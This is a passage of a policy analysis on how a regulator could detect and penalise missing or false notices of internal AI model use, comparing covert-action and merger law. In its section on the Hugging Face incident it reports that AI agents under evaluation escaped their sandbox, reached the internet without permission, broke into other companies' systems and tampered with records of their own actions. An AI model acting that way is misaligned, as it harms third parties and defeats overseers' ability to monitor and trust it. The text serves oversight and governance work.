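The regulator could refuse credit for a late notice without imposing a heavy penalty. It could accept Larkspur's correction, fine the company little or nothing, and still record that it had used the model for three weeks without telling anyone. H.R. 9477 would allow this, since Commerce would have to consider any good-faith effort to comply when setting a penalty. The bill would also let companies report before they had all the facts and add the rest later. A company that honestly can't tell whether a trial has become use could file a precautionary notice,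 which would take an officer a few hours.

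## How would anyone learn that a notice was missing or false?

A false notice is easier to catch than a missing one because it contains claims that an investigator can test. If Larkspur had claimed that its monitor caught 99 of 100 planted sabotage attempts, an investigator could ask for the results. But officials could hold an accurate notice about Tern 4 and have no record of another model that a second team at Larkspur was using. An investigator would first have to find out that the other model existed.

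Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify or disprove. She worries that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science. Her objection applies most strongly to a judgement that a model is safe, and much less to a start date or a list of permissions, which can be checked against the company's own records.

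California already has this problem with its quarterly summaries. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the news site Mission Local.

### What the Hugging Face break-in exposed

The legislators were meeting about the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when they escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased model was chiefly responsible. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the pre-release model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

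People inside OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks before the Hugging Face breach (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026; Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
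| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to agents; they decided the evaluation could continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and resumed testing; the leaders handling it didn't know about the message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without OpenAI's knowledge |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack |
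| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly disclosed its role |

Accounts differ on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face and how it learned of its role in the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. Sources told Reuters that the companies first spoke on July 20, and that OpenAI had realised its role after Hugging Face's post on July 16. OpenAI replied that the Reuters story contained inaccuracies but didn't identify them. In a timeline based on an OpenAI conference talk, the software developer Willison writes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, which Hugging Face had already cancelled because the attackers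 had used them.

Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI got in touch, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The federal government therefore probably first heard about the attack from the victim. OpenAI has said it communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives no date.

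The government probably wouldn't have learned anything sooner from an internal-use notice. The research model was in training and evaluation when the trouble occurred, so a notice tied to its first real use might never have been required. If OpenAI had filed one anyway, the officer who signed it could have left out the most important fact, what another team saw in May, without lying. When preparing the notice in early July, the officer would naturally have asked the leaders handling the security incident about known misbehaviour, and they hadn't heard what that team saw.

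A duty to report worrying behaviour would have had a better chance. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report. If that period had begun with the alert on June 27, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 4, a week before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the staff who saw the alert thought testing could continue, so they might not have recognised it as something to report. OpenAI could also have cited the bill's exception for tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's existing law.

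### How much an incident can reveal

An incident can expose an unreported model only if somebody notices the damage and traces it to the developer. Hugging Face noticed the damage. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote afterwards that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated, but OpenAI publicly identified itself.

One disclosure can lead to others. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged that some of its models broke into three companies' systems during tests. Meta disclosed a similar case. Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI hadn't made public. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models may also have targeted government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone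 after government websites*). Nobody knows how many other incidents companies have not disclosed. Merken and Scarcella found no general US duty to disclose alarming behaviour discovered in testing if it hasn't caused concrete harm.

Even a famous incident may not show whether a company told the truth. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. Forlini reports that it asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, while Mission Local describes a period starting on June 26. Either way, the investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident, so they couldn't establish which managers had known about the warning signs, and when. A regulator would need that information to show that an officer had knowingly signed a false notice.

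Members of Congress have had trouble getting more information. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside inquiry, and that new research suggested the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. Senator Josh Hawley objected that OpenAI had redacted important details, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Office of Representative Casar wrote that the company still hadn't released logs he had requested. Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena, which is harder to refuse than a letter.

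Logs may not be reliable evidence, though. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked on a large project to tamper with records of their own actions. Companies would have to protect their deployment logs from models as well as staff.

### What employees could report

Employees are the people most likely to discover a missing notice, because they know which models they use. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company.

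An engineer who only uses the model wouldn't qualify for that protection. California's general whistleblower law covers employees more broadly when they report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. But using an unannounced model without telling the government breaks no law today. A notice requirement would make a missing notice a violation that any employee could report under that law.

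First, the employee would have to know that the notice was missing. Larkspur's filing is confidential, so most of the 240 people with access to Tern 4 wouldn't know whether it exists. The regulator could issue a reference number for each notice, and the law could require the company to display that number wherever staff select the model. Anyone offered a model without a number would know that something was wrong. The numbers wouldn't help much if the only users were five executives who had agreed to keep quiet.

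Reporting a problem can also be risky. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

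The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company needs to control confidential information, and an employee with a valid concern can still break a reasonable rule. But the dispute shows a weakness in SB 53, whose list of protected recipients doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who told an evaluator about an unreported model might have to rely on company policy for protection. A notice law could add approved evaluators to the list, at least for information about missing or false filings.

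### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can look for problems without waiting for an employee to come forward. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff can use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

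In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

An evaluator with broad access might well come across a model missing from the government's files, but one with a narrower scope might check everything within it and never encounter that model. Both arrangements are voluntary, so a company that planned to hide something could decline to have evaluators or keep them away from the relevant team.

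Redaction can remove much of the evidence, as it did in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

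That is a reasonable bargain for a public report, but a regulator authorized to see secrets shouldn't have to accept it. A notice law could let evaluators send their unredacted findings to the office that receives notices. If an evaluator discovered an unreported model, that office would then learn which company was responsible, even if the company's name stayed out of the newspapers.

### Can an outsider check a risk report?

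METR has tested how much a reader can learn from a company's own document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on the internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

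The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so officials would need to see the internal version.

The review also shows that reading a report is not enough to verify it. METR could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but it had to take most of the facts from Anthropic. It also could not have been sure that the report covered every model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains how the company treats unreleased models, and the most capable one it covers is an internal model called only "Model 2". If Anthropic had left Model 2 out, readers might not have learned from the rest of the document that it existed.

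METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Besides a private version of the report, it had extensive unpublished data from inside the company. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so they don't show exactly how much the extra access helped. Still, an official deciding whether to question a notice would want to know that a company's models might have crossed the company's own warning threshold.

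### Audits and computing records

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor could examine records and systems and interview staff, but the company could restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets. Members of the Gang of Eight have complained about similar limits. The audit would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The bill requires internal-use summaries separately from that framework, so an auditor might give a good report without noticing that a summary was missing.

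The licensed verifiers that the bill would assign to the very largest developers look more useful. They would report at least every six months, to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the company couldn't edit the report first. Each verifier would have to describe any material limits on its access, and a senior member of its staff would certify that the report left out nothing material. But verifiers would get records by requesting them from the developer, and they can't request the records of a model they don't know exists.

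A verifier could use computing records to decide where to look. A company that leaves a model out of a notice still has to train it on chips that somebody paid for. Suppose Larkspur has 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Training a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would occupy all of them for about 29 days. A verifier who compared the company's total computing use with the amount used by its reported projects would have a good chance of noticing a gap that large.

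Using a model is much easier to hide than training one. In the earlier example, 500 engineers took 50 working days to use 10^24 operations. Larkspur's chips could perform that many in about seven hours. Spread over ten weeks, the work would take up roughly 0.4 percent of their capacity, which could go unnoticed. A company could also label the work as customer service or testing. Computing records are therefore good evidence that a large model exists, but a verifier would need access logs and code records to show that staff were using it.

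Some of this evidence could come from outside the company. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has copies of the bills, though it may not know what the developer was running. No such independent record exists for a company such as Google, which owns its data centres.

### Leaks and the press

Covert operations have often come to light through accidents and journalism. On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying weapons to the rebels and captured an American crew member, Eugene Hasenfus, which exposed the secret supply operation. The Beirut magazine's story about the Iran arms sales followed a month later, and a newspaper alerted Goldwater to the CIA's part in the harbour mining. These cases can't show how often secret operations are exposed, because the ones that stayed secret aren't in the record.

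A covert action has witnesses abroad, including the people it is meant to influence, while a model that writes code inside Larkspur may affect nobody outside it for months. But AI companies employ many people who talk to reporters and move to competitors, and four people spoke to Reuters about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's tests.

A journalist who learned about an unreported model might not realise that the notice was missing, because notices are confidential. The office that receives them could tell at once by checking its files, and it could check every credible press report this way with very little effort.

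| Channel | Could it reveal a missing notice? | Could it reveal a false notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Yes, if someone traces the harm to the model | Yes, if investigators can see what the company knew |
| Employees | Yes, if they can tell whether a notice exists | Yes, if they know what it contains |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if their access covers all internal models | Yes |
| Experts reading the filing alone | No | They can find weak arguments and contradictions, but few false facts |
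| Audits | Only if auditors look beyond the models the company reports | Yes |
| Computing records | They can reveal a hidden training run, but seldom hidden use | They can contradict training figures |
| Press | Yes, if officials compare stories with their files | Occasionally, through leaked documents |

Congress could make a missing notice easier to detect by requiring a quarterly list of every model above the computing threshold, whether or not staff were using it. An officer would sign a statement that the list was complete. If Larkspur omitted the second team's model, that statement would be false, and auditors could look for the omission by comparing the list with training records and access logs. The company couldn't excuse the omission by calling the team's work a trial. If OpenAI's research model was large enough, a list covering the quarter that ended on June 30 would have included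 it. The government would then have learned that the model existed, but not that its agents had already reached the internet.

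## What could replace Congress's control of money as the means of enforcement?

Section 3094 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code forbids every part of the government from spending money on a covert action until the President has signed a finding, whether Congress appropriated the money or it is "otherwise available". If the CIA wants to buy transmitters for a foreign radio network, the person at the agency who releases the money therefore has a reason to ask whether the President has signed one. The ban applies even if nobody sues or proves that the operation is dangerous. Another clause forbids intelligence agencies from spending money on an activity for which Congress has denied funds.

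Larkspur pays its engineers and buys its chips with money from customers and investors, so neither rule would affect it. A notice law would need some other way to deter developers from ignoring it.

### How the White House got around the Boland amendments

Congress's control of money has failed before, even against the government's own agencies. In the 1980s, Congress tried to limit support for the contras, the Nicaraguan rebels, through spending restrictions named after Representative Edward Boland. The first, which the House approved 411 to 0 in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money for the purpose of overthrowing Nicaragua's government. The administration kept funding the contras, who had that purpose, and argued that only the US government's own purpose mattered.

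Congress then capped funding for the contras at $24 million for fiscal year 1984. From October 12, 1984, it cut off military support from the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities". According to an account published by the American Presidency Project, President Reagan nevertheless told his staff to find a way to keep the contras going.

By May 1984 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, had persuaded Saudi Arabia to give the contras $1 million a month, according to *Part I* of the Independent Counsel's report. The White House also moved the work of supporting the contras to the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the President. The President's Intelligence Oversight Board decided that Congress's funding ban didn't apply to the NSC because it wasn't an intelligence agency, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits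 in Oversight* (2022).

Congress's investigating committees rejected that argument, reasoning that the ban would have been meaningless if the White House could escape it by giving the CIA's job to someone else. The Independent Counsel also concluded that the support violated the Boland amendment, according to NC State University's *More Details of the Iran Contra Scandal*.

The cut-off made the operation harder, because officials had to ask foreign governments and private donors for money and hide what they were doing. But it couldn't stop an administration that had another source of funds.

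The dispute over the NSC also shows why a law should state clearly whom it covers. In 1991, when Congress banned spending on covert actions without a finding, it applied the ban to any "department, agency, or entity" of the government. An AI law would need similarly broad wording, or Larkspur could move Tern 4 to a subsidiary and claim that the subsidiary owed no notice.

### How large would a fine have to be?

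A company that cares only about money will file if:

chance of detection × fine > gain from not filing

Suppose Larkspur's managers think filing a notice creates a 2 percent chance of a leak that would cost the company $500 million. Their expected gain from not filing is then $10 million. To deter them, the fine must exceed $40 million if they think the government has a 25 percent chance of catching them, or $200 million if they think the chance is 5 percent.

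California's maximum is far below either figure. Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2025), a large developer that breaks SB 53 faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. Even if detection were certain, that penalty would only have equalled Larkspur's gain.

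In the table, Larkspur has the same $50 billion in revenue and uses Tern 4 for 42 days without filing an internal-use notice. No law yet penalises this failure to file, so the last two columns show what would happen if each maximum penalty applied to it.

| Law or bill | Breaches covered | Maximum | Fine for 42 days | Chance of detection needed to outweigh a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
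| California, SB 53 | Missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaches of the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million | Too small even if detection is certain |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | Operating a frontier model without a current company registration; false information in the registration; unpaid fees | $10,000 a day | $420,000 | Too small even if detection is certain |
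| FRONTIER Act, general penalty | Breaches of its transparency and reporting rules, including a missing internal-use summary | $1 million per violation per day | $42 million | 24% |
| Great American AI Act draft | Breaches of its framework, reporting and audit rules | $1 million a day | $42 million | 24% |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intentional or negligent breaches of the duties for general-purpose models; misleading information; refusing access for evaluation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1.5 billion | 0.7% |

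The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists a penalty of up to $1 million a day for breaking the draft's transparency rules. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the same maximum applies to failed audit duties and material misrepresentations. Even a full year at that rate would total $365 million, or about 0.7 percent of $50 billion.

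New York's penalties are close to California's. When Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Only the EU fine grows with the company. It is based on turnover from the previous financial year, so a company whose revenue had tripled since then would pay much less than 3 percent of its current revenue. The Commission could fine Larkspur over Tern 4 only if the Act covered a model that never leaves the company, and whether it does is still disputed.

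A penalty can also rise with the cost of training the model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have tied some penalties to the cost of the computing power used in training, up to 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones. But the bill reserved those penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a late statement alone wouldn't have qualified.

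These figures are maximums, and a court might impose much less the first time a company failed to give notice. On the other hand, a company might fear bad publicity more than the fine. The calculation also assumes that the company wants money. An executive who expected Tern 4 to give them lasting power over competitors or governments might consider even $1.5 billion worth paying.

### Orders to stop using a model

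The FRONTIER Act's registration rule has the smallest penalty in the table but is the nearest equivalent to the ban on spending without a finding. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current registration. The Attorney General could fine the company and also ask a court for an injunction, which might stop the company from using any of its frontier models until it registered.

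Congress could apply the same rule to each model, so that nobody could use Tern 4 until the government had received notice of it. An engineer asked to load the model onto Larkspur's servers would then have a reason to ask for proof that the notice had been filed, just as a CIA finance officer has a reason to ask for the finding.

A court could also order the company to stop using the model for as long as it had used it without notice. If each day without Tern 4 cost Larkspur $5 million in lost work, a 42-day stop would cost $210 million. The expected loss would exceed the $10 million gain if the chance of detection were above about 5 percent. Officials wouldn't have to work out what the model was worth, because the loss would grow with the company's reliance on it.

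An abrupt stop could do harm, though. Larkspur might be using Tern 4 to watch for hackers, so a judge would need the power to exempt that work. The order also wouldn't undo what the model had already done, and Larkspur would still have the code Tern 4 had written. Officials would need access to the company's systems to check that staff had stopped using the model.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders address danger instead of missing paperwork. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend internal use only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The July 2026 text of the bill would allow an order against Larkspur to run like this:

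| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| March 11 | Last day for Larkspur to request a hearing |
| April 10 | If Larkspur asked on the last day, the Secretary must decide by now |
| April 12 | The Secretary issues a final order, before the provisional one expires on April 15 |
| July 11 | The final order expires unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding of risk |

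Larkspur couldn't avoid the order by retraining Tern 4 or by moving it to an affiliate. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on Tern 4's output, which could include Tern 5. The company would face penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. A person who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

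But the Secretary couldn't use this power just because a notice was missing. A company that hid a model might also have hidden the evidence that the model was dangerous.

A bill from Representative Ted Lieu, co-sponsored by Nathaniel Moran, has much the same limit. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or restrict a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company could owe up to $2 million a day for having no way to shut its model down, and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the larger penalty is about 15 percent of daily revenue, so the company might still decide to pay it for a while.

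The government has already interrupted access to models without either bill. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls later that month. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, so a similar order might also disrupt internal use. Such an order would be a poor penalty for failing to give notice, because its effect would depend largely on how many foreign staff the company employed.

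### Liability for the person who signs

A fine on Larkspur falls mainly on its shareholders, while the executive who decided not to file may keep their job and bonus. Making that executive personally liable changes the decision more directly. Even a small chance of prison could outweigh the executive's small share of a $10 million corporate gain.

If Congress made only the signer of a false notice liable to prison, a dishonest executive would be safest signing nothing. The law should therefore also cover any officer who knowingly lets staff use a model without a notice. An officer who honestly mistook a trial for testing should face at most a correction or a small fine. Otherwise, companies would struggle to find competent people willing to sign.

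Prosecutors would still have to prove what the officer knew, so personal liability seems best suited to deliberate concealment, while a stop order seems better for ordinary failures to file.

### Contracts, chips and security help

Congress does control some money that developers want. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Federal agencies can also bar a company from new contracts for serious misconduct, usually for up to three years. The risk of losing $200 million would outweigh Larkspur's $10 million gain if the chance of detection were above 5 percent.

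The threat of losing government contracts would mean little to a developer with no government customers. It might also be hard to believe if an agency depended on the developer's model, because the agency would lose its supplier. Officials could also use a minor filing error to punish a company they disliked. If Congress used this penalty, it should probably require a court to find a serious violation first.

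Access to chips matters more to developers than most contracts do. Congress could bar chip makers and cloud companies from supplying large amounts of computing power to a developer that hadn't filed its notices. But Larkspur could keep running Tern 4 on the 100,000 chips it already has. The restriction wouldn't affect the company until it needed more chips to train a later model, perhaps a year after the violation. Chip makers would also have to know whether their customers had filed, which could reveal something about confidential models.

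Energy policy has a similar drawback as a means of enforcement. The government could refuse to lease federal land for a data centre or to speed up its permits, but this would affect future buildings, not the model that staff were already using. A company that built on private land might avoid the penalty entirely.

Withdrawing government help against hackers could make matters worse, because a thief who stole Tern 4 could harm people outside Larkspur. It would make more sense to offer the help as a reward for filing, which could include warnings about foreign hackers and advice on protecting the model. A company would then gain less by staying silent. The offer would appeal most to companies already worried about theft, and least to one whose executives didn't want officials looking closely.

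### A waiting period, as in merger law

For decades, merger law has required private companies to give the government confidential notice of their plans. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 forbids companies to complete certain large mergers until both sides have notified the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and a waiting period has ended. In 2026, the requirement can apply to deals worth more than $133.9 million.

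An officer or another authorised person certifies each company's form. The agencies keep the filings secret except when they need them in legal or administrative proceedings, but Congress may see them. The parties ordinarily wait 30 days before completing the deal. During that time, the agency reviewing the deal can ask for more information, which is called making a second request. The wait then usually continues until 30 days after the parties supply the information. An agency that still objects must generally ask a court to block the deal.

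The FTC's *Merger Review* says the vast majority of deals go ahead after the first review. Serious cases take much longer. Investigations that end in a settlement, a lawsuit or some other public outcome have averaged roughly 10 to 12 months in recent years, according to figures in Collins (2026), *The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process*.

The fine for breaking the merger notification rules is small. Baker McKenzie's *United States 2026 HSR notification thresholds announced* (2026) gives a maximum of $53,088 a day, or about $2.2 million over 42 days. The statute applies the penalty to officers and directors as well as companies. A modest fine can work when the chance of detection is high, and a large merger is very hard to hide because customers, competitors and newspapers usually notice it. Internal use of a model is much easier to hide, so an AI law couldn't rely on the same fine.

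Merger law has another sanction that would transfer better to AI developers. If a company substantially fails to file or to answer a request for information, the agencies can go to court, and the judge must ordinarily extend the waiting period until the company complies, so withholding information delays its own deal. Larkspur would have a similar reason to answer questions about Tern 4 if its staff couldn't use the model until it answered them.

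An AI regulator could also keep notices informative by borrowing from the merger form, which requires companies to hand over certain studies and reports prepared by or for their officers and directors. The regulator could ask for the test summary that the chief executive read before approving internal use. Lawyers would find it harder to fill that document with vague language if the chief executive needed it to make a real decision.

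But regulators can ask for too much. In February 2026 a federal court struck down a greatly expanded merger form because the FTC hadn't shown that its benefits reasonably outweighed its costs. Congress could reduce that risk for AI notices by listing the main questions in the statute.

### Would a waiting period amount to licensing?

Under merger law, a company may complete a deal when the waiting period ends, even if officials have said nothing, and the government has to persuade a court to stop it. A waiting period is not legally a licence, which would require an official's approval before the company could act. In practice it can come close to one, because some companies abandon a deal to avoid a long investigation or a lawsuit.

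Delay would matter even more for AI. If Larkspur filed its notice on January 4, 2027, planning to start using Tern 4 the next day, a 30-day wait would hold it back until after February 3. If officials asked for the missing biological weapons study and Larkspur delivered it on February 15, a second 30-day wait would end on March 17, 71 days after the planned start. By then, a company that produced a new checkpoint every week would have ten newer versions, and the original request would be almost pointless even though officials had never refused it.

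A long wait would also make the law harder to enforce, because it would increase the gain from not filing. At $5 million a day, skipping a 30-day wait would save Larkspur $150 million, on top of the $10 million from avoiding a possible leak. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $640 million to deter this. For a three-day wait, it would have to exceed $100 million. A 42-day stop order costing $210 million would therefore be enough for a three-day wait but not for a 30-day one.

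The case for waiting is that some consequences are hard to reverse. Collins explains that Congress wanted agencies to review mergers before they close because blocking or fixing a deal then is much easier than repairing the damage afterwards. Similarly, officials can't easily remove Tern 4's influence once it has produced training data for Tern 5. Even a three-day wait would let a technical official read Larkspur's notice and ask why nobody was reviewing that data.

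Critics can reply that officials might not know what to ask. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points to the government's lack of technical expertise and regulatory capacity. Officials who didn't understand a notice might let every waiting period expire. Or they might keep asking for more information because delay felt safer than being wrong, while foreign developers wouldn't have to wait.

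Letting an AI regulator shorten the wait could be dangerous too, because the regulator could favour companies that shared their models with the administration. The merger agencies can let a deal proceed early, and the law partly guards against favouritism by making them publish each such decision. But publishing a decision about Tern 4 would reveal that the model existed. A fixed wait for everyone would avoid the problem, with the 48-hour emergency exception for cases such as an attack on the company's network.

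The government would also need legal grounds to stop a developer once the waiting period ends. When a merger review ends, the agencies can sue under a law against deals that may substantially lessen competition. The United States has no comparable standard for using an AI model internally, so officials might understand the danger and have no legal way to prevent it. The FRONTIER Act would supply a standard, "imminent catastrophic risk", but the Secretary could apply it without first going to court. If officials also had a long waiting period that they could extend themselves, developers could reasonably call the system licensing. With a three-day wait that only a judge could extend, Larkspur could start using Tern 4 on Thursday, January 7, unless the government had persuaded a court that the notice was incomplete or the Secretary had issued an emergency order.
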